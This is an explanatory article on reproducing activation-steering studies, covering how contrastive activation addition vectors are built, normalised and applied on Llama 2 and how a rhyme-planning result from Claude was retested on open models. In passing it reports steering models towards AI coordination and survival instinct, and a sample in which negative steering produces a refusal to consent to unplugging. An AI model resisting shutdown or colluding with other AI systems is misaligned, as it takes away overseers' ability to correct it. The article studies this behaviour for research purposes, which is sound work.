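# Reproducing activation-steering results from incomplete method descriptions

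## Activation steering, contrastive activation addition and the meanings of "reproduce"

Activation steering is a family of methods that change a language model's output by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. Researchers have used it to make chat models more or less sycophantic and more or less likely to refuse requests. It needs little data and almost no extra computation, but it involves a fair number of settings, and a paper may not report them all. A second team checking the result then has to guess the rest, and its findings may depend on those guesses.

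### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how they generate text in five steps. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

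In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads a vector at each token position and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that an experimenter adds after layer 13 can influence every layer after that.

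Llama 2 7B Chat, an open Meta model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers, and at each layer its residual stream holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 vectors, one for each layer and position. Anyone implementing a steering method has to choose which of these vectors to read and which to modify.

Steering also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that features such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond roughly to directions in this space. Braun thinks this is almost certainly not true of all features, though many seem to come close. In Braun's experiments, steering worked less reliably for behaviours whose positive and negative examples overlapped along the steering direction. A weak result can therefore come from the behaviour itself rather than from a mistake in the setup.

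### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which much later work builds on. CAA averages the difference in activations over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise, whereas an earlier technique, activation addition, used a single pair.

The procedure starts with contrast pairs. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, with a different answer letter at the end of each copy. One of Braun's examples offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. For a short-sightedness vector, the copy ending in the letter for "10 dollars now" is the positive example and the other copy is the negative one.

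The experimenter runs the model on both copies and records the residual stream after one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. The copies are identical up to that letter, so the difference between the recordings should reflect the choice and not the question. The difference also reflects the letter itself, since Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by "A" and "B". The letter's effect averages out only if the positive answer is "A" about as often as "B".

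The steering vector v is the mean of these differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ [ a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer) ]

Here a(...) is the activation recorded at the chosen layer. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so v is also the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Pairing the positive and negative texts differently therefore leaves v unchanged, as long as the texts themselves stay the same.

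During generation, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the residual stream h, usually at the layer that supplied the vector:

h′ = h + c × v

The coefficient c sets the strength of the steering, with positive values pushing towards the behaviour and negative values pushing away from it. Other names for c in the literature are multiplier, strength and scale, and other symbols are λ and α. CAA adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

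The effects can be large or absent. In Llama 2 13B Chat, steering at layer 13 with c = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one that accepts changes to the model, from 0.57 to 0.83, and c = −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, both settings lowered the score, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with c = 1 and 0.56 with c = −1. A reimplementation that showed no rise in sycophancy on that test would match the paper.

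### A worked example

Two numbers per activation are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three contrast pairs give these recordings:

| Pair | Positive activation | Negative activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 6) | (2, 1) | (2, 5) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (3, 5) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The steering vector is v = (3, 4). Its norm, or length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

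Suppose the residual stream at some point during generation is h = (8, −6), which has norm 10. With c = 1, the shifted activation is (11, −2), a move of 5 units, or half the norm of h. With c = −2, it is (2, −14), a move of 10 units in the opposite direction.

If a paper reports "coefficient 1" without mentioning normalisation, some readers will divide v by its norm before using it. They get (0.6, 0.8), and the same coefficient now moves h by one unit, to (8.6, −5.2). The direction is correct, but the move is a fifth as long as the original. They would need c = 5 to match it, which they can't determine from the paper.

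### What a steering experiment has to fix

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, catalogue 14 hyperparameters in a steering pipeline, from the rule for pairing examples to the sampling temperature. Their list ends once the model has produced its text. Scoring the text, and choosing what to compare it with, add further choices. Grouped more coarsely, the decisions come to eleven:

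| Decision | What a description has to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint, and whether it is a base or a chat model |
| Prompt template | Instruction tags, system prompt, and how the answer begins |
| Contrast data | The texts, the number of pairs and their origin |
| Position read | The token whose activation enters the average |
| Layer | Where to read and where to add, and whether the count starts at 0 or 1 |
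| Normalisation | Whether v keeps its raw length or gets a fixed one |
| Position steered | Prompt, answer or both, and every token or only some |
| Coefficient | The value, and the sweep or other rule behind it |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, length, seed, samples per prompt |
| Scoring rule | Answer probabilities or a judge model, with its prompt and scale |
| Comparison conditions | The unsteered model, a prompting baseline, a control vector |

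A steering coefficient means little unless we know how the vector was normalised. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) defines the steering vector as having length one, while the length of a vector from the CAA formula depends on the data. Deshpande and colleagues generated text with both kinds of vector at the same coefficients, then used it to train classifiers that detect hallucinated answers. They measured the classifiers by AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a coefficient of 1.0, the classifier trained on text from raw CAA vectors had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.99 for the one trained on text from the unit-length version.

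Coefficients do not carry over between methods either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) searches coefficients from 1 to 5 for one method and from 0 to 36 for another. A usable record takes little space. One table in the same paper gives the temperature (0.6), the top-p cut-off that limits sampling to the most likely tokens (0.9), the seed (42), the maximum length (1,024 tokens) and the judge model (gpt-oss-120b).

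Token position determines where the steering vector is added and also affects its size relative to the activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that activation norms vary strongly across the positions of a prompt, with the first token an outlier in Llama and Qwen models. Across generated tokens, the norms are nearly constant in most chat-style models. In the worked example, v is half as long as an activation of norm 10 but a twentieth as long as one of norm 100.

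*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) observes that most methods either steer a single position or use one coefficient at every position they steer. Even then, it can be unclear which positions are steered. Deshpande and colleagues add the vector to the final token in every forward pass (one run of the model over its input). That includes the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. An instruction to steer "the generated text", taken literally, excludes that token. If the test scores only the first token of the answer, steering would then have no effect on the result.

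Scoring rules also differ. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question, while Deshpande and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 and a scale from 1 to 5. Separately, a control vector, which is a random or unrelated vector of similar size, shows how much change any disturbance of that size would cause.

### Reproduction, reimplementation and generalisation

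People say "reproduce" for at least three activities, and the difference matters most when an attempt fails.

- Reproduction, in the narrow sense, means rerunning a study with its original code and data.
- Reimplementation means testing the published result with new code based on the description.
- A generalisation test tries the finding on a model, dataset or task outside the original study.

The literature has no settled terms for these. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) use "reproducibility" only when a different team obtains the results with the original authors' code and data, and "replicability" when that team uses its own code, its own data or both. By these definitions, reimplementing CAA from the text is replication.

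Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, uses one word for both. Reproducibility there is the ability of independent investigators to draw the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original investigators shared. What varies is the type of documentation:

| Type | Shared material | What a second steering team still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Text only | All code and data, and every setting the text leaves open |
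| R2 Code | Text and code | The contrast data and test questions |
| R3 Data | Text and data | The code that reads, averages and adds activations |
| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data | Hardware and a working software environment |

Panickssery and colleagues published their code, including the evaluation scripts, so a team can get well beyond R1 with CAA. However, the open-ended scores depend on GPT-4, which the repository cannot include. A team that works from the paper alone is at R1 and has to work out the details the paper omits.

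Gundersen also grades how closely the results match. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the second run produces the same outcome, which for steering would mean the same completions. It is analysis reproducible if the outcomes differ but the same analysis still leads to the same interpretation. It is interpretation reproducible if only the conclusion is the same, for instance that adding the vector makes the model more willing to accept changes. With random sampling and a different judge, a reimplementation can often achieve only interpretation reproducibility.

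When a reproduction shares more material with the original study, a match is easier to get but less informative. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that the same code on the same data will probably return the same result even if that result is wrong. A matching result from an independent implementation is better evidence, because that implementation is unlikely to contain the same bug. A failed attempt, however, is harder to interpret when it shares less material with the original.

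If the original code and data do not give the reported numbers, there are few possible causes. The software environment may have changed, a file may be missing, or the run may depend on a random seed or particular hardware. Otherwise, the published numbers did not come from the published code. All of these causes concern the original study or its packaging, and an investigator can check them one at a time. Raff and colleagues add that if a second team cannot obtain a result with the original code, there is no special reason to expect new code to succeed.

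A failed reimplementation has more possible causes. The original result may be wrong, the new code may contain a mistake, or the reimplementer may have filled a gap in the description with the wrong value. Gundersen cites a team that could not fully reproduce the results of the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero because the first paper lacked several details. If a steering paper leaves four settings open and each has three plausible values, there are 81 versions of the experiment, and one failed run rules out only one of them. The failure begins to count against the original claim only after the team has varied the open settings or learned their values from the authors or their code.

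A generalisation test can fail even when the original result is correct. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) therefore assess whether an interpretability finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task separately from whether it can be reproduced. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field lacks clear principles for when a finding about one model should extend to another, and that researchers need to say which aspect of the finding they expect to carry over. One such aspect is position, which can be absolute or relative. Layer 13 of a 32-layer model might correspond to layer 13 of an 80-layer model, or to layer 32 or 33 if relative depth matters. Trott found only limited consistency of position, even between copies of a model that differed only in their random seed,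 but measured attention heads, which are components inside a layer, rather than steering vectors.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that the best layer differs between architectures and that a new model needs its own layer sweep. If a team skips the sweep, reuses a layer chosen for another model and finds no effect, the choice of layer may be the only reason.

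## What the contrastive activation addition paper specifies and what it leaves open

Panickssery and colleagues ran a layer sweep for CAA and describe how they did it. They describe most of their other choices too, but some of the descriptions are in places where a reimplementer may not look. They mention normalisation only under Limitations, so anyone who builds CAA from the method section alone will get the formula right but will probably add vectors of the wrong length.

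Later papers cite the work as either Panickssery et al. or Rimsky et al., because the first author published as Nina Rimsky in the August 2024 proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The paper's first version appeared on 9 December 2023 and its fourth on 5 July 2024.

### Data, prompts and code

The contrast data are the best-documented part. The paper covers seven behaviours: coordination with other AI systems, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward (a preference for small immediate gains), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. An appendix lists how many contrast pairs went into each vector, from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for sycophancy and hallucination, with 50 test questions per behaviour. The paper introduces new question sets for hallucination and refusal and includes examples of both. The other questions come from a public collection that language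 models helped to write.

These counts are precise enough to check against later work. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied the same seven behaviours but made a new split of the questions. For five of the behaviours, Raj's totals equal the sum of the original vector and test sets, such as 340 questions for corrigibility and 458 for refusal. For sycophancy and hallucination, Raj had 1,500 questions each, compared with 1,050 each in the original paper, so at least some of that data is different.

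Other appendices include the system prompts for the prompting baseline and the instructions for the GPT-4 judge. The main text gives the rating scale as 1 to 10, but the judge's instructions use 0 to 10. The results include averages as low as 0.20, which are possible only on a scale that starts at 0. The appendix with the judge's instructions doesn't give the version of GPT-4 or its temperature.

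The instructions also show that the survival-instinct scale runs opposite to what its name suggests, since an answer that accepts being switched off scores 10. In the sample completions, adding the vector produces a promise not to resist unplugging, and subtracting it produces a refusal to consent. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets and used the opposite sign. Their prompt for inducing survival instinct tells the model that it wants to avoid being shut down. A team that relies on the name could compute the vector with the wrong sign and report the reverse of the published effect.

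Panickssery and colleagues published their code under a licence that permits reuse. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, lists 278 commits (saved changes) to the repository, the last from 23 May 2024, six weeks before the fourth version of the paper. The paper links to the repository rather than to a particular commit, so readers can't be sure which version of the code produced the tables.

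This comparison was made without access to the code. In the table below, "left to the code" therefore marks choices that any working program must contain, and "absent" marks information that a program need not contain.

| Decision | Where the answer is | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Vector formula, token read | Method | Mean difference at the answer letter |
| Positions steered | Abstract, and again under future work | Every position after the user's prompt |
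| Layer sweep | Main text | Multipliers of −1 and 1, on the held-out test questions |
| Coefficient range | Main text | Narrowed after exploration, by text quality |
| Number of pairs | Appendix E | 290 to 1,000 per behaviour |
| Judge instructions | Appendix L | One prompt per behaviour |
| Normalisation | Limitations | Same magnitude for all behaviours |
| Order of the search | Limitations | Layer first, at a constant multiplier, then the multiplier |
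| The common magnitude | Left to the code | |
| First steered token | Left to the code | |
| Layer numbering, from 0 or 1 | Left to the code | |
| What counted as poor text | Absent | |
| Commit behind the tables | Absent | |

The contrastive activation addition paper reports that computing one behaviour's vector took about five minutes on a single GPU, so compute time is not a major obstacle to trying several interpretations of the details it leaves open.

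### Normalisation

Panickssery and colleagues found that their seven datasets produced vectors of different lengths. They scaled the vectors for all behaviours to a standard magnitude before applying any multiplier. They explain this in a paragraph headed "Vector normalization choices", near the end of the paper.

Suppose vector A has a raw norm of 2, vector B has a raw norm of 6, and the common norm is 4. Normalising doubles the length of A and cuts B to two-thirds of its length. A reimplementer who skips this step gets the following:

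| Vector | Raw norm | Move at c = 1, normalised | Move at c = 1, raw | Raw coefficient that matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2/3 |

If the behaviour score rose by 0.05 per unit of movement, the original experiment would show a gain of 0.20 for both behaviours. The reimplementer would find 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B, and might conclude that B is three times as easy to steer. No single coefficient corrects both. Doubling the coefficient corrects A, but it moves the activation for B by 12 units instead of the original 4, which may make the text incoherent.

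The error also matters when an experimenter adds several vectors at once. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that the behaviours with the longest raw vectors then dominate. Normalising the vectors doesn't fully solve that problem, because their directions usually overlap, so the effect of each coefficient depends on the others.

A reader who does find the paragraph still doesn't learn what the common magnitude was. Raj gives an explicit rule:

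ṽ = (m / ‖v‖) × v

Here ‖v‖ is the norm of the raw vector, and m is the mean norm of the raw vectors for all seven behaviours at the same layer. In the example, m = (2 + 6) / 2 = 4. This is a natural reading of the original paragraph, but scaling every vector to length one would also fit its wording.

Under Raj's rule, the length of each vector depends on which other behaviours are in the study. A team that tests only behaviour A computes an average length of 2, leaves the vector unchanged, and steers half as hard as the original at the same coefficient. If the paper used this rule, the team would need the vectors for all seven behaviours to reproduce the result for one.

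### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

Panickssery and colleagues did not normalise their steering vectors across layers, because the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth and they wanted each vector to keep the "natural norm" of its layer. They compared layers at multipliers of −1 and 1, then tried a range of multipliers at the best layer. They acknowledge that this could have skewed the choice of layer, because different layers may need different multipliers.

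Raj measures relative steering strength as η = |c| × m / r, where c is the multiplier, m is the norm of the steering vector, and r is the average norm of the unsteered residual stream at the layer. A vector of norm 4 with c = 1 has a relative strength of 0.10 where r is 40, and 0.04 where r is 100. The CAA tables give only the multiplier, but reporting η beside it would let readers compare layers and models directly.

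After scanning every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, Raj also tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers centred on the best one. This largely removes the dependence on a single multiplier, but the search would still miss a layer outside those nine that needed a larger coefficient.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" computes its vectors without the test questions, but uses those questions both to choose the layer and to report results. The best of 32 layers on 50 questions will tend to look a little better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. Tan and colleagues chose their layer on a separate validation set and also arrived at layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat, so the choice looks sound for that model, though the published effects may still be somewhat too large.

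The layer is less clear for the 13B model. "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" gives the best layer as "usually 14 or 15", but it uses layer 13 for the table of multiple-choice results and layer 14 for the tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. It doesn't explain the difference. A reimplementer who wants to match a particular table should use the layer in that table's caption, not the general recommendation.

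The paper reports narrowing the range of coefficients after exploring how larger values affected text quality, but it gives no measurable threshold and elsewhere calls text quality "subjective". Its main results use multipliers of −1 and 1, while its sample completions use −2 and 2, so the samples show a stronger intervention than the one behind most of the numbers. The caption for the samples also omits the sampling temperature.

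### What would count as success

A team that settles all these points still has to decide which pattern to reproduce. The 13B sycophancy result doesn't meet the obvious requirement that positive steering raises the score above the unsteered level and negative steering lowers it, because both directions lower the score from its unsteered 0.63. The text nevertheless describes all behaviours as consistently steered.

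The smaller model also has exceptions. Panickssery and colleagues report these scores for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, without any finetuning. The multiple-choice score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, and the open-ended score is GPT-4's average rating.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: −1 / 0 / +1 | Open-ended: −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
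| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Only the scores for corrigibility, hallucination and survival instinct rise from left to right in both columns. On the multiple-choice questions, positive steering slightly lowers the scores for sycophancy and myopic reward. On the open-ended questions, negative steering more than doubles the AI coordination score, and steering barely changes the refusal score, though it has a large effect on refusal in the multiple-choice version.

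The claim of consistent steering is better supported if it means only that steering at +1 scores higher than steering at −1. Every row in the table passes that test, and so does 13B sycophancy, at 0.60 for +1 and 0.56 for −1. But the test is weak, since open-ended refusal passes by only 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, and a vector that lowers a behaviour in both directions can pass if it lowers it less at +1 than at −1.

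Sampling error makes the small differences more doubtful. Tan and colleagues criticise earlier steering work, including this paper, for its lack of error bars. With 50 questions, the standard error of an average near 0.63 can be as high as 0.07, which would happen if the model gave every answer a probability of 0 or 1. The error on the difference between two conditions is probably smaller, because both use the same questions, but calculating it requires the scores for each question. A reimplementation in which positive steering raised 13B sycophancy to 0.66 would reverse the sign of the published change, but it would not be strong evidence against the paper.

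Corrigibility is a better target for a first attempt. Steering changes its multiple-choice scores by a large amount, and its open-ended scores move in the same direction. A team that can't reproduce those changes probably has a problem in its code or in one of its assumptions. Sycophancy is much less useful for this check because the direction of the effect depends on the test. In the 7B model, positive steering lowers the multiple-choice score and raises the open-ended one. The paper also reports results for the sycophancy vector on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. The effect there was as predicted, but small. In the 13B model, adding the vector lowered the average score by 0.03, and subtracting it raised the score by 0.02.

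The CAA paper claims that steering does little harm to general ability. It tests this on ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with each question reduced to two options. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, the largest drop in the table. Guessing would give 0.50, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Results from MMLU with its usual four options can't be compared with these numbers.

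### How later papers restate the method

Many researchers learn CAA from a later paper's summary, and these summaries differ. Tan and colleagues, for example, write that they follow the CAA protocol but describe adding the vector "at the last token position", whereas CAA adds it at every position after the prompt.

"Last token" can mean two things. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes adding the vector once, at the final prompt token, so that single addition has to influence the whole answer. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), the last token is first the final prompt token and then each newly generated token. The second meaning is close to the original method, since every generated token gets the vector.

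When a program steers only the last position, whether earlier additions keep their influence depends on the software. Most programs store their intermediate results for earlier tokens and process only the newest token at each step, so the earlier additions persist. A program that reprocesses the whole text at each step loses them. Tan and colleagues scored a single choice between two answer letters, so this difference could have had little effect on their results. It could matter a great deal to someone who uses their description to generate long answers.

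Papers also differ in which token they read the activation from. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes CAA as reading the last token, while *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses the penultimate one. With multiple-choice pairs, both can refer to the answer letter, depending on how the text ends. Braun ends each text with an opening bracket and the letter, so the letter is the last token. If the text also includes the closing bracket, the letter is usually the penultimate token, and reading the last one gives the activation for a bracket. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* doesn't have to choose a single token because it averages over all the tokens of a written-out answer, but this is a different measurement from reading the activation at the answer letter.

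Later studies have reproduced the normalisation step least faithfully. Braun used the same 7B model, the same layer and a multiplier of 1, but kept the raw mean difference. Tan and colleagues also kept raw vectors for their main experiments. They argue that the mean difference already has a suitable size, so a multiplier of 1 is comparable across concepts and layers. Panickssery and colleagues, however, normalised their vectors because the sizes differed between behaviours. At the same multiplier, the two follow-up studies may therefore have steered some behaviours more strongly than the original did and others more weakly.

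Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, normalised their vectors and describe their method as following Rimsky, but they scaled each vector to the average norm of the individual pair differences. That average is never smaller than the norm of the mean difference, and it can be much larger. If two pairs have differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), the mean difference is (3, 0), with norm 3, but the average norm is 5. The rule therefore lengthens a vector most when its pair differences point in very different directions.

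Ali and colleagues also added the vector at every token position and measured the percentage of correct answers, whereas the original paper averaged probabilities. If the probability of an answer rose from 0.55 to 0.95, the original score would change considerably but theirs would stay the same.

| Source | Activation read at | Length of the vector | Vector added at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Answer letter | Same for all behaviours | Every position after the user's prompt |
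| Tan and colleagues | Answer letter | Raw | Last token position |
| Braun | Answer letter | Raw | Every step of generation |
| Ali and colleagues | Last token | Average norm of the pair differences | Every position |
| Raj | Answer position | Average norm across behaviours | From the start of the answer |
| *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* | Average over the answer | 1 | Last token at each step, at three layers |
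| *Steering Awareness* | Last token of the prompt | Raw | Last token of the prompt |

*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* uses three adjacent layers, so a coefficient of 1 adds a total of three units by the third, unless the model cancels some of it along the way.

The name CAA is also used for quite different systems. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a reimplemented CAA baseline for a model that controls robots. The baseline uses the difference between activations from successful and failed attempts at a task, scaled to length one, rather than contrast pairs in the original sense. The experimenters tried four strengths and reported the best one for each task, chosen on the same 30 episodes that they used for evaluation. This favours the baseline, but beating or losing to it is weak evidence about the method that Panickssery and colleagues tested.

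## Attempts to reproduce steering results obtained on closed models

Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2, which anyone can download, but several other well-known steering results come from Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are not public. Outsiders can't read Claude's residual stream or add a vector to it, so they have to try the finding on another model. Every such attempt therefore tests whether the finding generalises, even if it is titled a replication.

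Missing settings are harder to recover when the original model is closed. A team reproducing CAA can try several values for an unreported setting on the original model and see which one gives the published scores. On a different model, the scores would probably differ even with the correct value, so a mismatch doesn't show that the guess was wrong. The code may be missing too. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* applies Anthropic's work on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Llama 3.1 8B, because Claude is closed and Anthropic has not released the code.

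### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit", and the researchers concluded that it had chosen candidate words before starting the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the idea on small open models.

The original experiment used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates a language model's MLPs (the parts of each layer that process each token position separately). It breaks the MLPs' computation into features, only a small share of which are active at any position. Each feature has an encoder that measures how active it is and decoder vectors that it writes to the residual stream. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Injecting a feature means adding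 its decoder vectors to the residual stream, so it is activation steering with vectors from the transcoder instead of from contrast pairs.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline between the two lines. They suppressed both, injected a feature for "green" from another poem, and repeated this at one token position after another. According to Jacopin, only the intervention at the newline changed the final word. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time.

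According to Jacopin, the original gives no numerical steering strength or unsteered probabilities, and its figures are interactive rather than numerical. Neither the model nor its transcoder, which has 30 million features, is accessible. Jacopin instead used four open base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six open transcoders. Because the original steering strength was missing, Jacopin tried eight values from 0.5 to 100. A table in the study lists the differences between the two protocols.

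The most important substitution was in the method for finding features. Anthropic's researchers started from a particular completion and traced which features had contributed to it. No tool could do this for the open transcoders on consumer hardware, so Jacopin compared every feature's decoder vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, kept the features that pointed to English words, and grouped them by rhyme. This search finds features that make a model output a word, but it could miss features that represent a word planned for later, which might look quite different.

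At a position where the features for the old rhyme are inactive, the intervention amounts to:

h′ = h + s × d(new word) − s × Σ d(old rhyme)

Here s is the strength and each d is a decoder vector. The program applies this at one token position, in the layer where each feature starts and in every later layer.

Jacopin splits the original result into three claims:

- The intervention works at only one position.
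- That position is the newline before the line, well ahead of the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are already active at the newline.

The claim about a single position could be true even if the model selected its rhyme only at the end of the line. The evidence for planning comes from the newline and the features active there.

### Results for seven combinations

The test poems had four lines and stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about", the fourth read "And found a hidden passage", and the injected word was "around". Jacopin recorded the probability that the next token would be the injected word, for every position and strength. The study covered five model-transcoder pairs, two of them with two rhymes each, for a total of seven combinations. mntss and BlueLightAI published the transcoders.

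| Model | Transcoder | Original rhyme | Best strength | Increase over unsteered | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426,000 features | -out | 25 | 9,974,880× | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524,000 features | -ee | 25 | 806,260× | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 33,860× | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 157× | 0.0000045 |
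| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 16.4× | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 5.4× | 0.0000015 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 3.8× | 0.0000008 |

Each combination had one effective position, as in Claude, but in six of the seven it was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and in the other it was one token earlier. Steering at the newlines did not change the probability. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of prompt and injected feature from an earlier study. An effect was detectable in 247 of them, and it always peaked at the last token.

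One would also expect the largest effect at the last token without any planning, because a vector added there can raise the probability of "around" directly. Jacopin checked this by injecting random features and seeing where each one most increased the probability of its own word. That position was the last token for all ten features on Gemma, nine of ten on Llama, and six of ten on Qwen3-0.6B, so a single effective position is weak evidence of planning.

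The size of the effect separates the rhyme features from the random ones, at least on Gemma and Llama. On Llama, the best random feature gave its own word a probability of 0.0029, compared with 0.85 for the rhyme feature. On Qwen3-0.6B, the rhyme feature reached 0.009 and the best random one 0.0023, which is too close to count as evidence that the particular feature mattered. Jacopin calls an effect behavioural only if the probability is at least 0.1, and only two of the seven combinations reach that threshold.

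Ratios make the effect look larger, since even after an increase of 33,860 times, the injected word would appear less than once in a hundred attempts. They also caused a problem in one of the study's own controls. Before the experiment, Jacopin registered the prediction that random features would raise the target word's probability by less than ten times. Only Gemma passed, because on the other models many random features raised the probability of common words such as "that" and "myself" by 10 to 200 times. After the results came in, Jacopin switched to absolute probabilities, which stayed below 0.00007 in all 60 random draws. The paper discloses this change, and the absolute probabilities determine what the model writes.

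### The effect of strength, feature and transcoder

The best strength ranged from 1 for Qwen3-0.6B with the "-teen" rhyme, where the effect declined as the strength rose, to 25 for Gemma and Llama. A replication that picked one strength in advance would have understated the effect in most combinations. Strengths may also not be comparable between transcoders, because s multiplies decoder vectors whose lengths can differ. Ordinary steering vectors have the same problem. When Jacopin reran a rhyming study by Maar and colleagues, the vectors' lengths ranged from 4 to 116 across three models.

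The choice of feature mattered even more. On Qwen3-0.6B with the smaller transcoder, Jacopin first injected the top feature of the new rhyme group, which raised the target word's probability to 3.5 times its unsteered value. Injecting the feature closest to the word "myself" instead raised it to 33,860 times that value, from about one in a million to 0.009. A word-specific feature is not always the better choice, because for the "-teen" rhymes the feature for the whole group did better by a factor of three.

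If a paper reports one hand-picked feature per condition without saying how many others were tried, it omits a number that can change the result by four orders of magnitude. Readers can't recover that number by running a sweep, because it depends on how the feature was selected, not on the intervention.

Jacopin attributes the differences in effect size mainly to the transcoder rather than the language model. Most of the table can't separate the two, because the mntss transcoders appear only with Gemma and Llama, and the BlueLightAI ones only with Qwen3. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3-0.6B with the "-ation" rhyme, where the model, the target word and the rule for choosing the feature are the same. The effect is 33,860 times with one transcoder and 5.4 times with the other. This is good evidence that the transcoder matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between Qwen3 and the other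 models comes from it.

The contribution of suppressing the old rhyme also varied. Injecting the new feature alone kept 96% of the effect in one Qwen3 combination, about 33% in another, and about 7% in another. Someone who omitted the suppression because a summary said only "we injected a feature" could get nearly the full effect or almost none.

In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features that were active at the newline. Jacopin's experiments on open models used the same kind of intervention but did not test suppressing active features. The intervention worked at the last token, where the features for the old rhyme were inactive in all seven combinations, so "suppressing" them only meant adding their decoder vectors with a negative sign.

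### Tests at the newline

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin ran another experiment in which the prompt stopped at the newline after the third line. The model wrote the whole fourth line while the program steered at that newline. The experiment used four combinations, including a second Gemma transcoder with 2.5 million features, and produced 8,640 lines in 36 runs.

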